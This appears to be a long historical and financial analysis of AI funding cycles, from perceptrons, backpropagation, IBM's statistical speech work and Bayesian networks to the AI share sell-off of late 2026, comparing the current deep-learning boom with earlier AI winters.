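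By the mid-1960s, SRI was running out of money for Minos, a neural-network machine. Its researchers hired one of Minsky's students to teach them Lisp and then built Shakey, the robot that DARPA stopped supporting in the 1970s. Participants gave Olazaran these accounts in 1989, more than twenty years after the events. But Nils Nilsson of SRI had written in 1965 that no efficient method existed for training all the layers of a network, so they did not invent this technical problem later as an excuse.

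Minsky may still have influenced these decisions. He had argued with Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s and had consulted for SRI. He and Papert were also competing for funds. Papert later acknowledged that part of their motive was to stop money and effort from being "dissipated" on neural networks.

Rosenblatt continued his perceptron research with less money. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research recalled that the office could offer only $40,000 or $50,000, and that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before 1969. A Cornell colleague said in a 1971 tribute that Rosenblatt had once received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and was a victim of the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted military research funding. That figure may include grants from several agencies, some for his work on other subjects. Neither Denicoff nor the colleague blamed Minsky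 and Papert's book *Perceptrons*. Rosenblatt was still working on a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak when he died in a boating accident in 1971.

The book probably did more to prolong the decline than to start it. Many readers took its results as proof that all neural networks were useless, although the proofs covered only simple ones. Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that a leading 1983 textbook by Elaine Rich dismissed the approach in two sentences. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks throughout the period, complained of the "dampening effects" of Minsky and Papert's hostility.

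Perhaps a few hundred people worldwide were working on neural networks in the early 1970s, according to *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology* (Rappa and Debackere, 1991). They included Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. Much of the work took place in neuroscience and psychology, where people did not depend on AI researchers' opinion of it. Minsky's 1981 claim that ten years had passed without another significant paper on perceptrons is misleading if applied to neural networks as a whole.

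### Backpropagation and a boom during the second winter

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper in Nature on backpropagation, a method for training networks with hidden units. Others had worked out versions of it earlier, but this paper made it widely known.

Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to an error, starting from the output and working backwards. In the simplest case, a hidden unit multiplies an input *x* by a weight *w*, and the output unit multiplies the result by a weight *v*, so the output is *v* × *w* × *x*. If *x* is 1 and *v* is 3, raising *w* by 0.1 raises the output by 0.3. The program calculates every weight's effect this way and adjusts each one slightly to reduce the error.

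In a real network, each unit also applies a smooth function to its total. The perceptron's hard threshold would not work because a small change in a weight usually leaves the output unchanged, so the program can't calculate whether to raise or lower the weight.

One early demonstration was NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. It took in seven letters at a time and chose the sound of the middle one. After about 12 hours of training on 1,024 words, it was 95 per cent accurate on those words, and it reached 78 per cent on a further passage from the same speaker. DECtalk, a commercial system with hand-written rules, still did better, but NETtalk impressed researchers because it had taken a summer to develop, compared with years for DECtalk.

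Neural networks then boomed while the expert-systems market was collapsing. A conference in Utah in April 1986 drew 160 people, one in San Diego in June 1987 drew 1,500, and its successor in 1988 drew 2,200. DARPA approved $33 million for neural networks over 28 months, with work due to start by July 1989. The annual rate was less than a third of what DARPA's own study had proposed, but the agency was cutting its AI budget heavily at the time. Most other large American funding agencies had neural-network programmes by 1989, as did the European Community.

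The second AI winter began while neural network research was recovering. A forecaster who assumed that every branch of AI loses funding at the same time, or who measured only total funding, would miss this.

### From cheque reading to ImageNet

Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, produced the first prominent commercial success. Its researchers began training neural networks to read handwritten digits in the mid-1980s, using examples from the US Postal Service, which wanted to automate ZIP code reading. Yann LeCun developed convolutional networks there, which look for the same small features in every part of an image and so overcome much of the perceptron's difficulty with shapes that change position. In 1996, after successful field trials, NCR built the technology into machines that read cheques for banks.

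LeCun entered "practically a dead field", according to a newspaper profile quoted in Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research*. Interest in neural networks rose in the late 1980s but did not last, and Haigh describes them as marginal until the 2010s.

*La revanche des neurones* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) compared the impact of papers on neural networks and on symbolic AI, and found neural networks clearly ahead from the mid-1990s. But the comparison leaves out rival statistical methods and includes papers by engineers who only used neural networks as a tool. Neural networks could therefore overtake symbolic AI by this measure while remaining unfashionable among machine learning researchers.

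Canada became the centre of the work that led to deep learning. Hinton had left Carnegie Mellon for the University of Toronto, partly because he objected to American computer scientists' involvement in the "Star Wars" programme. From 2004 the non-profit Canadian Institute for Advanced Research funded a network of researchers that he directed. Other groups worked in Montreal, New York and Lugano. In 2009 Hinton and two graduate students spent a few months at Microsoft applying neural networks to speech, and matched a system the company had been developing for more than a decade.

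The result that changed most people's minds came in 2012, in a contest to classify photographs from the ImageNet database. Entrants trained their programs on 1.2 million labelled images in 1,000 categories. AlexNet, a network by Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, had an error rate of about 15 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent for the runner-up. AlexNet ran on graphics processors, chips made for video games that could cheaply do many calculations at once.

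A French researcher who described the announcement to Cardon and colleagues recalled that someone asked LeCun whether such networks differed fundamentally from his designs of the 1980s. LeCun replied that they were exactly the same. He was exaggerating, because AlexNet combined several newer techniques, but the main idea was the same. More than twenty years had passed before researchers had the data and computing power it needed.

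### Speech recognition at IBM

According to Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, IBM began its research on continuous speech because it worried that computers would become so powerful that customers would stop needing better ones. It expected speech recognition to use a lot of computing power. *Between Signal and Symbol* (2019) recounts that IBM's group started in 1972, three years after John Pierce, who had chaired the ALPAC committee on machine translation, called for all speech recognition research to stop.

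Fred Jelinek, who soon took charge, was an information theorist who had gone to IBM for a summer job. Few people in the group knew anything about speech. They treated recognition as a problem of guessing a message from a distorted signal. For a sound *A*, the program looks for the words *W* that give the highest value of

P(*A* | *W*) × P(*W*)

The first term is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound, and the second is the probability that anyone would say those words.

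Suppose a lawyer says "the court ruled", but the last word sounds slightly more like "rude". The probability of that sound might be 0.3 if the word was "ruled" and 0.5 if it was "rude". In the training text, "the court" appears 2,000 times and is followed by "ruled" 40 times, a probability of 0.02. If the probability of "rude" coming next is only 0.0001, multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.006 for "ruled" and 0.00005 for "rude". The program correctly chooses "ruled" without using rules of grammar or information about what a court is.

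Counting three-word sequences in this way gives an estimated probability of zero to any sequence that never appears in the training text, such as "the court yawned", so the program can never print it. Jelinek's group therefore mixed in the frequencies of shorter sequences and single words. They also needed a great deal of text, which was hard to find in electronic form. Their largest source was about 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case.

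By 1984 the system could recognise 5,000 words, though speakers had to pause between words and train it to their voices. Haigh writes that a mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence, but Jelinek says special processors had brought the system close to the speed of speech by then. Jelinek ran the project, so he is more likely to be right, and Haigh may be describing an earlier version.

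IBM did not call this work AI, and DARPA's speech programme of the 1970s mostly relied on hand-written knowledge. But two graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, Jim and Janet Baker, built a statistical system called Dragon under the DARPA programme, and IBM then hired them. Jelinek considered Dragon clearly the best system in the programme, but that judgement favours his own statistical method, and other accounts usually choose Harpy. By the end of the 1990s, Dragon NaturallySpeaking, developed by veterans of the IBM and Carnegie Mellon teams, was transcribing continuous speech on home computers.

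### From speech to translation

IBM began building a statistical translation system in 1988, according to *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP* (Ney, 2012). The group trained it on Canadian parliamentary records, which exist in both English and French. It used the same formula, with a French sentence in place of the sound and English words as the message to recover. None of the researchers spoke French, according to *Xiaochang Li, Divination Engines* (Green, 2026), a review of a history of language processing.

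Many linguists and AI researchers objected more strongly to the translation work than to the earlier speech work. They could regard speech recognition as signal processing, but had expected translation to require an understanding of meaning. After the government's long withdrawal from machine translation, a company with its own reasons to fund the research developed the method that revived the field.

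By about 1992 statistical methods had entered the mainstream of language research. DARPA helped by holding joint workshops for speech and language researchers from 1989 to 1994 and by giving them common tests. The tests favoured statistical systems, which Green reports were particularly easy to evaluate this way. Their success may therefore partly reflect how DARPA chose to measure progress.

Jelinek also recalled visiting Jacob Schwartz at DARPA in 1987 to ask for a large public collection of American text. Schwartz, who cut the agency's AI budget, immediately assigned someone to organise it. This eventually led to the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, which distributes text and recordings for research.

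### Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks

Unlike the IBM group, Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, worked within AI and published his work as AI research. Early AI systems mostly used logic, in which a statement is either true or false. Some expert systems attached a degree of confidence to their conclusions, but calculated it from rules that Haigh calls arbitrary. In the mid-1980s Pearl developed Bayesian networks, which represent causes and effects as a diagram and use probability theory to update beliefs.

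Suppose a car fails to start if its battery is flat or its tank is empty, and for no other reason. On any morning there is a 10 per cent chance of a flat battery and, independently, a 5 per cent chance of an empty tank. The chance that the car fails to start is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5 per cent. If it fails, the chance that the battery is flat rises to 0.1 ÷ 0.145, or about 69 per cent. If the driver then finds the tank empty, that explains the failure, and the chance of a flat battery falls back to 10 per cent.

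A system built on rules such as "if the car does not start, suspect the battery" cannot easily retract a conclusion in this way, but a Bayesian network does so automatically. The network also avoids one form of the combinatorial explosion. Describing every combination of 20 yes-or-no facts takes more than a million probabilities, but if each fact depends directly on at most two others, the network needs no more than 80.

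Pearl set out his probabilistic method in a 1988 book, and leading researchers soon adopted it. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which gave probabilistic methods a prominent place and became the standard textbook. Only one of its 27 chapters was about neural networks. Pearl received the Turing Award in 2011. Deep learning did not develop directly from his methods, and he has criticised current systems for merely fitting curves to data.

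### Careers and changes of name

The evidence that researchers renamed their work is stronger than the evidence that they left it. Neural-network specialists generally preferred the terms "machine learning" or "pattern recognition". Michael Wooldridge chaired the main European AI conference in 2011 and invited machine-learning researchers to help choose its papers, but few were interested. AI's bad reputation was part of the reason, but by then these researchers also had their own conferences and little need for his.

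Established academics seem to have been fairly safe. Haigh has found no sign that universities dropped AI courses or that AI professors left for other subjects in large numbers. But grants became harder to get, which reduced opportunities for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Nobody appears to have counted how many AI doctorates were lost as a result.

A survey of neural-network researchers suggests why losing students could matter. Rappa and Debackere received replies from 720 people in 1990 and classed the earliest quarter to enter the field as pioneers. Among the academics, nearly 70 per cent of the pioneers had entered the field as students, compared with about 54 per cent of later entrants. Compared with later entrants, the pioneers said the availability of funding had mattered less to their choice of field. They were also prepared to continue for more than ten years at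 the current rate of progress, while most later entrants would have continued for two to five.

These figures probably exaggerate how determined early researchers were. The survey went to people who published on neural networks in 1988 or 1989, so it left out anyone who had given up before then. Older pioneers were also more likely to have retired, which would raise the share of those surveyed who had started as students.

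Some people who changed direction did well. Marcian Hoff, who had helped Widrow invent the learning rule later used in modems, went to Intel and became known for inventing the microprocessor. Others changed methods within the same field. Eugene Charniak had spent years trying to base computational linguistics on logic, which he later called a "false track" that he and many others had taken (Brown University, *Charniak gets lifetime award*, 2011).

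### Whether the winters helped

Careers like Charniak's support the hopeful view that AI winters free people and money from a failing approach. Haigh argues that AI became more varied in the 1990s as researchers lost faith in the old methods. The most direct evidence is that Schwartz, at DARPA, cut funding for expert systems while starting to fund neural networks and supporting the collection of text.

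IBM's speech group started in 1972, Pearl was developing Bayesian networks by the mid-1980s, and the backpropagation paper appeared in 1986, when attendance at AI conferences was at its peak. All three lines of work began before the second winter, so it cannot have freed anyone to start them. At most it helped them spread, and even that effect is hard to separate from other causes. In the same years, computers were getting cheaper, electronic text was becoming easier to find, and DARPA was introducing common tests.

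Neural networks, the obvious alternative to symbolic AI in the 1970s, gained even less from the first winter. When DARPA became stricter with the leading laboratories, it wanted military applications, and neural networks could not offer those either.

The research that ended also has to be weighed against any benefit. Widrow's group and SRI stopped trying to train networks with several layers about twenty years before the backpropagation paper. Backpropagation uses only calculus, so with steady funding someone might have developed and publicised it much sooner. But Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that a larger perceptron would have been pointless with the electronics of the 1960s. Both points may be right, in which case the lost funding delayed the theory by years and useful products by much less.

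The 1990s also had failures, such as artificial life, which studied self-reproducing programs that mutate and compete. It attracted a lot of interest early in the decade and then faded as a general approach. People who cite the benefits of the winter tend to mention neural networks and leave out artificial life. The most serious gap in the evidence is that nobody has compiled a list of the projects that lost funding, so we can't tell how many were promising.

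Japan apparently moved from the Fifth Generation project to neural networks without an AI winter, whereas the United States changed direction during one. Funders can drop a failing method and still fund the field, so the gains that people credit to the winter may have come from the change of direction, and the cuts may have been unnecessary.

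## The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Shares in AI companies fell steeply in November 2026 and had recovered only part of the loss by early December. Forecasters still expected spending to grow, so this was not yet an investment bust, but more of that spending now depended on lenders. Meanwhile, AI models were improving quickly.

### From the October record to early December

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, reached a record on 6 October, when its members were worth about $70 trillion. They lost roughly $8 trillion, or more than 11 per cent, over the next six weeks, according to *'Doesn't answer the big questions'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

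One of the sharpest drops followed the US midterm elections on 3 November. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voters backed candidates and ballot measures that sought to limit data centre construction. Shares rose the next day but fell on 5 November as investors considered what the results meant for the industry. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, quotes Dina Powell McCormick, the president of Meta, as saying that building in the United States was "going to be harder" and that every hyperscaler (one of the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres) was considering other countries.

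The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, had its worst day in 19 months, according to Radar Digital's *Nasdaq falls 5.52% and enters correction amid AI stock selloff* (2026). Shares in the chipmakers AMD and Micron each fell by more than 17 per cent. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the selling to the vote on data centres. Prices then rebounded for a few days. *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%* (Choe, 2026) reported on 11 November that shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had jumped by 24.7 per cent.

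On 12 November Jensen Huang resigned after 33 years as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, amid a personal scandal. Nvidia then announced quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier and better than investors had expected, but its shares fell 23 per cent in the week to 20 November. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November in the largest stock market flotation ever. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq index fell 10 per cent that week, its steepest weekly fall since 2020.

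Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, and its shares rose 33 per cent in a day. After the previous week's fall of 23 per cent, this left them 2 per cent above where they had started (0.77 × 1.33 = 1.02). A price that moves this much when a company changes its chief executive is poor evidence about the prospects of AI. The S&P 500 regained about $3 trillion of its $8 trillion loss the same day, which left it about 7 per cent below its October peak.

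The recovery was unsteady after that. Anthropic's shares briefly fell below their offer price later that week, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026), and the S&P 500 and Nasdaq were heading for their worst November since 2008. On 4 December AI shares fell again after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its revenue target. The S&P 500 closed that day at 7,297, one point lower than a week earlier, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). A trader quoted in APA's *US-Börsen mit deutlichen Abschlägen vor dem Wochenende* (2026) thought investors still lacked the conviction for a real turnaround.

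These were the changes on five of the main trading days:

| Date | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November | −4.4% | −5.5% | −9.3% |
| 20 November | −3.7% | −5.3% | about −14% |
| 23 November | about +5% | +6.5% | +33% |
| 27 November | +1.6% | +2.3% | – |
| 4 December | −1.5% | −2.4% | −7.8% |

High interest rates also put pressure on share prices. The US government was paying about 5 per cent a year to borrow for ten years, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its rate in December. Higher rates reduce the present value of distant profits. At 4 per cent a year, $100 due in ten years is worth about $68 today, but at 5 per cent it is worth about $61. This hurts AI companies more than most because investors expect much of their profit to come years from now. But rates can't explain the whole fall. On 4 December more companies in the S&P 500 rose than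 fell, according to the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026), so investors were selling technology shares in particular.

### Spending in 2026 and 2027

The research firm TrendForce forecasts that nine large cloud companies, four of them Chinese, will spend $957 billion in 2026 on capital expenditure (long-lived assets such as data centres and chips), about twice as much as in 2025. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that TrendForce has raised its forecast for growth in 2027 from 50 to 60 per cent.

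Dan Ives, a technology analyst who is usually optimistic about the industry, became more cautious after the elections. On 5 November Ives still expected the large technology companies to spend well over $1 trillion in 2027, but thought growth would peak that year instead of in 2028 or 2029. Ives estimated that American developers would drop at least 10 per cent of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres they had planned, and that regulation could hold up as many as 20 per cent for much longer.

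Ives was predicting slower growth, which alone can hurt the companies that supply data centres. Suppose spending rises from $957 billion to $1.5 trillion in 2027 and then to $1.65 trillion in 2028, so that its growth drops from nearly 60 per cent to 10 per cent. A chipmaker whose share price was based on another year of 60 per cent growth would lose much of its value while still selling more chips than ever. AI shares can crash in this way without an investment bust.

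All these figures for 2027 are forecasts, and companies can change their plans. McCormick spoke of building in other countries, which would move spending without necessarily reducing it. Nvidia, which has supported many customers' projects, told investors it would be "disciplined and selective" about doing so in future. Nvidia's caution is a more direct sign that funding is tightening, since some of those customers may be unable to build without its help.

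Global funding for AI, one measure of investment, had already fallen before November. Minevich (2026), in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*, puts it at $239.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $153.1 billion in the second and $103.3 billion in the third, a drop of 57 per cent in six months. A few enormous deals can determine quarterly totals, so three quarters are too few to establish a trend. The third-quarter figure is much smaller than the cloud companies' capital expenditure, which averages about $240 billion a quarter on TrendForce's forecast for the year.

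### The turn to borrowed money

Free cash flow is the cash a company earns from its operations minus its capital expenditure. A company that earns $100 billion and spends $120 billion on data centres has a free cash flow of −$20 billion. It has to cover the difference by borrowing, selling shares or using its savings.

In September the London firm Arete Research estimated that capital expenditure would take nearly all the hyperscalers' operating cash in 2026 (Saxena, 2026, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*). The European Central Bank (ECB) found a slightly worse picture in November, when it concluded that free cash flow had turned negative that year for most American hyperscalers, according to Croucher.

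The ECB also cited forecasts that the biggest American technology companies could spend a total of about $5.5 trillion by 2030. If that covers 2026 to 2030, it averages $1.1 trillion a year, close to what Ives expects for 2027. The companies could reach that total without raising annual spending much after 2027, but they would have to keep spending at about that rate for several years.

Much of the money will come from debt. The Bank of England estimated that hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales were on course to more than double in 2026 and exceed $305 billion, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8 per cent of all bonds sold by companies with good credit ratings. Minevich cites a Morgan Stanley projection of nearly $570 billion for AI-related debt worldwide.

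Hyperscalers have also made large commitments that do not yet count as debt. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, explains how this works:

1. A hyperscaler signs a contract to use a data centre that another company will own.
2. The owner borrows the construction money from banks, bond investors or private lenders, who rely on the hyperscaler's promised payments.
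3. Under American accounting rules, the hyperscaler records the lease as a liability only when the data centre goes into use.

The ECB counted more than $4 trillion of such off-balance-sheet commitments at eight companies in mid-2026, well above the liabilities on their balance sheets. The Federal Reserve, using a different method, counted more than $3 trillion at seven companies. These sums are not all unpaid bills, because the companies will receive computing power in return. But they may have to pay for that power even if they no longer have enough customers for it.

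Another concern is circular financing, in which suppliers fund their customers' purchases. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which adds $5 billion from its own sales and buys $15 billion of chips. The chipmaker reports $15 billion of revenue, but only $5 billion came from people paying to use AI. Some real deals are larger. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on an Ohio data centre campus for OpenAI, one of its customers. ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić writes in the foreword to the bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that circular financing makes underlying demand "hard to gauge".

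Lenders were treating the hyperscalers very differently from weaker companies that build on borrowed money alone. Lagarde (2026), the ECB's president, wrote on 6 November that heavy bond sales had raised the hyperscalers' borrowing costs, though with only small and temporary effects on similar companies. By contrast, the yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 passed 16 per cent in October. Minevich cites a Reuters figure of nearly 63 per cent for CoreWeave's chance of default within five years, which is about 18 per cent a year if the risk is spread evenly.

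Official concern had grown during the year. In January, *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, called the risks to the economy and the financial system moderate. By November, the ECB was comparing the rapid move to debt financing with the dotcom and subprime bubbles.

Slok (2026), chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, considers the present funding safer than the bank credit of earlier booms. Pension funds and insurers provide much of it, and unlike bank depositors, they cannot suddenly ask for their money back. Slok argues that such investors suit a data centre that will last 20 years. This is a good reason to expect fewer forced sales, but the investors could still lose money. The ECB's list of similarities with 2008 includes loans that outlast the assets they financed, and a data centre's chips are likely to need replacing long before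 the building does.

### AI capabilities in the same weeks

On 20 November, as the Nasdaq completed its worst week since 2020, METR, which evaluates AI models, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR uses mostly software tasks to estimate each model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

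The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks whose answers METR could check. The two figures are hard to compare exactly because the tasks changed, but the improvement is far too large for the change in tasks to explain.

The same day, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and one of the most famous problems in mathematics. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day. Anthropic had floated the day before the release, and its shares fell below their offer price just after it.

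These results are strong evidence that AI had not stalled technically. They are weaker evidence about scaling, because better methods can improve a model, not only more computing power. They are also weak evidence about revenue, because the $1 million prize for proving the Riemann hypothesis is negligible for a company of Anthropic's size, and customers may need months to reorganise their work around a model that can do longer tasks.

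OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier, after customers responded coolly to its new model, GPT-6.2. This was nearly 20 per cent below its internal target for the fourth quarter, which implies a target of about $62 billion. But customers who leave OpenAI may go to a competitor, so its flat sales do not establish that overall demand for AI has stopped growing.

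Technical progress can hurt investors. According to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026), the ECB thinks competition from cheaper models could undermine the earnings investors expect. If a new model does the same work with a tenth of the computing power, customers benefit, but the owner of an expensive data centre may have to charge less. Lower prices might also attract enough new customers to fill the data centre, so spending could rise or fall.

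### A burst bubble or a passing panic

Minevich is hopeful about the technology but not its financing, and argues that the era of unlimited AI spending is over. The companies involved depend on one another so heavily that one default could quickly cause others. Minevich expects a wave of distressed and underused data centres between 2028 and 2031, and compares the boom to the building of fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s. Those networks outlasted many of the companies that built them. Croucher also sees the November fall as a judgement on how companies finance AI, and thinks it could make them spend more carefully.

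Ives calls the fall a "panic driven sell-off" with several causes that happened to coincide, including the election results, opposition to data centres, Huang's departure and rising interest rates. On this view, AI's long-term prospects have not changed and investors are wrong to sell. The companies' results partly support this. Nvidia's revenue had doubled, and the ECB accepts that hyperscalers' earnings have broadly kept up with expectations.

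Ives's causes differ in how long they are likely to last. Nvidia reversed Huang's departure after 11 days, but limits on data centres and high interest rates could last for years. If Huang's departure had been the main problem, the market should have returned to its October level after Nvidia reinstated him. It recovered less than half of its losses that day and little more in the following two weeks.

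The bubble argument has a different weakness. Heavy debt makes a boom fragile, but it doesn't determine when the boom will end. The Bank for International Settlements pointed out in January that share prices were far higher than lenders' beliefs seemed to justify, yet shares rose to a record in October. The fall that followed was not exceptionally deep. The index lost 11 per cent and then recovered part of the loss, which is consistent with either explanation.

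On the evidence up to 4 December, investors had lowered their estimate of what AI companies were worth, and some lenders had become more selective. There was no sign yet of the large fall in spending that would make this an investment bust.

### Figures that would settle the question

Croucher suggests watching companies' spending plans, their free cash flow and the extra interest that lenders charge hyperscalers compared with safer borrowers. Revenue from customers who are spending their own money is also worth watching, because circular financing cannot inflate it.

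| Figure | Passing panic | Investment bust |
|---|---|---|
| New data centre contracts | Companies keep signing them, perhaps in other countries | Companies cancel projects and plan to spend less in 2028 than in 2027 |
| Extra interest on hyperscalers' debt | Falls back as bond sales continue | Keeps rising until weaker borrowers can't raise money |
| Revenue from independent customers | Grows fast enough to pay for the new data centres | Stays flat at several leading companies |
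| Free cash flow | Recovers because revenue grows | Recovers because companies stop building |

Free cash flow improves both when AI earns a return and when companies give up on it, so by itself it is an ambiguous sign. A modest cut in spending could also help the boom last. Richard Saperstein, an investment manager quoted by Croucher, expects slower spending to lengthen the cycle.

These figures will change at different times. Lenders can raise interest rates within days, while companies report revenue and spending every three months. Capital expenditure may be the last to fall, because companies have already signed leases on data centres that haven't opened yet. Total spending could keep rising for a year or more after companies stop ordering new capacity, so new contracts are a better early warning.

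Smaller companies could run out of money sooner than hyperscalers, which can keep building with cash from their other businesses even if their shares fall. CoreWeave depends on lenders, and OpenAI is preparing for a possible flotation in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). If investors refused to buy shares in that flotation and lenders stopped lending to companies like CoreWeave, the fall in share prices would start to reduce spending directly.

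## What the earlier cases share and where deep learning differs

AI lost funding for different reasons in each of the earlier cases, and deep learning in 2026 resembles some of them more than others:

| Case | Main funders | Revenue from users | Did the promised results arrive? | Immediate trigger | Was a rival technology cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1973 | Science Research Council | Almost none | Partly in automation, not in robotics | The Lighthill report | No direct rival |
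| DARPA in the 1970s | DARPA | None | The speech programme arguably met its target, but without a usable product | Demands for military usefulness from 1969; no second phase for speech in 1976 | No |
| Expert systems, late 1980s | Corporate customers, investors and DARPA | Some, but too little to sustain the industry | For some narrow tasks | Customers stopped buying | Yes for Lisp machines, no for the software |
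| Strategic Computing, 1983–1993 | DARPA | None | Yes for faster computers and speech recognition, no for most other AI | A new head of DARPA's computing office in 1987 | No, though scientific computing competed for the money |
| Deep learning, 2026 | Hyperscalers, chipmakers and, increasingly, lenders | Tens of billions of dollars a year | Many did, some sooner than experts expected | No large cut so far | Only other deep-learning models |

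Lisp machines were the only technology here that clearly lost to a cheaper rival. Their users could continue their AI work on ordinary workstations, just as a customer who switches to a cheaper AI model in 2026 is still using deep learning. Data centre builders could still lose business, because the leading models may need less computing power than companies expected, as Croucher points out.

### What the earlier cuts had in common

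In three of the four earlier cases, research depended on a single public body for funding. When the Science Research Council or DARPA lost interest, most researchers had nobody else to ask for that much money. Expert systems had many corporate customers, each deciding separately whether to keep buying, so their decline took years. Having few funders seems to affect how suddenly funding falls more than whether it falls.

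Several projects also had deadlines. DARPA's speech programme and its autonomous land vehicle both arguably met theirs, but the agency declined to continue either. At each deadline it had to decide whether to fund the next stage, and neither project had produced anything the armed forces were keen to use. Forecasters can use a deadline to estimate when a funder is likely to decide, but it is a poor guide to what the funder will decide.

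Some funders changed their priorities for reasons that had little to do with AI. The clearest example is the Mansfield Amendment, a product of the Vietnam War. In Britain, the conflict at Edinburgh also influenced funders, alongside real doubts about the research. The later cases fit this pattern less well, because Jacob Schwartz at DARPA objected to the research itself and customers gave up expert systems mainly because of the cost.

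Someone who followed only the technology would have had a fair chance of foreseeing the trouble with expert systems but would have missed the restrictions of 1969. In 2026 the pressures from outside the technology include high interest rates and voters' opposition to data centres, and both could continue however much the models improve.

### Whether hype causes winters

The usual explanation for AI winters is that researchers promise too much, results disappoint and funders withdraw. If this were enough, hype should have been noticeably lower in periods when no cut followed. The record does not show that:

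| Period | What people promised | What happened to the money |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Machine translation in important fields within about five years | Government support continued for about ten years |
| 1958 | A computer chess champion within ten years, and a perceptron conscious of its own existence | AI funding grew in the 1960s, although Rosenblatt's shrank |
| 1965 | Machines able to do any human work within 20 years | The military set stricter terms from 1969, but nobody has shown that total funding fell |
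| Early 1980s | Computers that converse, and programs that replace scarce experts | A boom until about 1986, then a collapse |
| 2016–2017 | Driverless cars on sale or for hire by 2019 or 2021 | Driverless-car companies raised $11.1 billion in 2021, $1.7 billion in 2023 and $18.7 billion in the first 11 months of 2026 |

The driverless-car figures, in 2025 dollars, come from Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese study of 914 AI companies. It also covers 239 public promises about AI that named a target year. Of the 124 with a recorded outcome, 13 were kept on time, 5 late and 17 in part. The other 89 have not been kept, and at least half of those have already taken 3.7 times as long as promised. Ford said in 2016 that it would have a car without a steering wheel by 2021, but in 2022 it and Volkswagen closed the company developing their self-driving technology.

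The promises are not a random sample. Elon Musk made 78 of them, mostly about driverless cars and robots, and bold promises are easier to find than cautious ones. Even so, with a success rate of about 10 per cent, broken promises are too common to explain the winters by themselves, since AI would then have been in a winter almost all the time.

A condition that is nearly always present is little use for forecasting. Suppose, for illustration, that hype was high before 90 per cent of funding cuts and in 80 per cent of periods not followed by a cut. Observing hype would multiply the odds of a cut by only 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1.

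Cuts can also happen without much hype. The Mansfield Amendment applied even to fields whose researchers had never promised thinking machines, and hype seems to have had little to do with the end of Britain's Alvey programme.

Hype probably does more to start booms than to end them. Huxiu argues that optimistic timetables bring in money before the technology is ready, and that much research would get no funding without them. On this view, hype increases the amount that investors can later withdraw, so it may help explain how deep a bust is, though it cannot be used to predict when one will come.

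Huxiu's investment figures also show that disappointment often stays within one part of AI. The study tracked yearly funding for separate applications and technologies, and in 14 of 84 year-to-year comparisons, funding fell by more than half. It fell by 86 per cent for business automation and 75 per cent for medical AI after 2021, and by 67 per cent for computer vision after 2020. But total private investment in AI, as measured by Stanford's AI Index, fell by only 28 per cent between 2021 and 2023, from $145.4 billion to $104.3 billion, and then reached $344.7 billion in 2025.

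Machine translation and speech recognition suffered in a similar way in the 1960s and 1970s, while the rest of AI was growing. Investors who lose faith in one kind of AI can often move to another. This is less reassuring in 2026, because so much of the money now supports large models and the data centres that run them. The AI Index figures show no fall of more than half in any year since 2013, but this short record covers only the deep-learning boom and its one setback.

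### Revenue, users and measured progress

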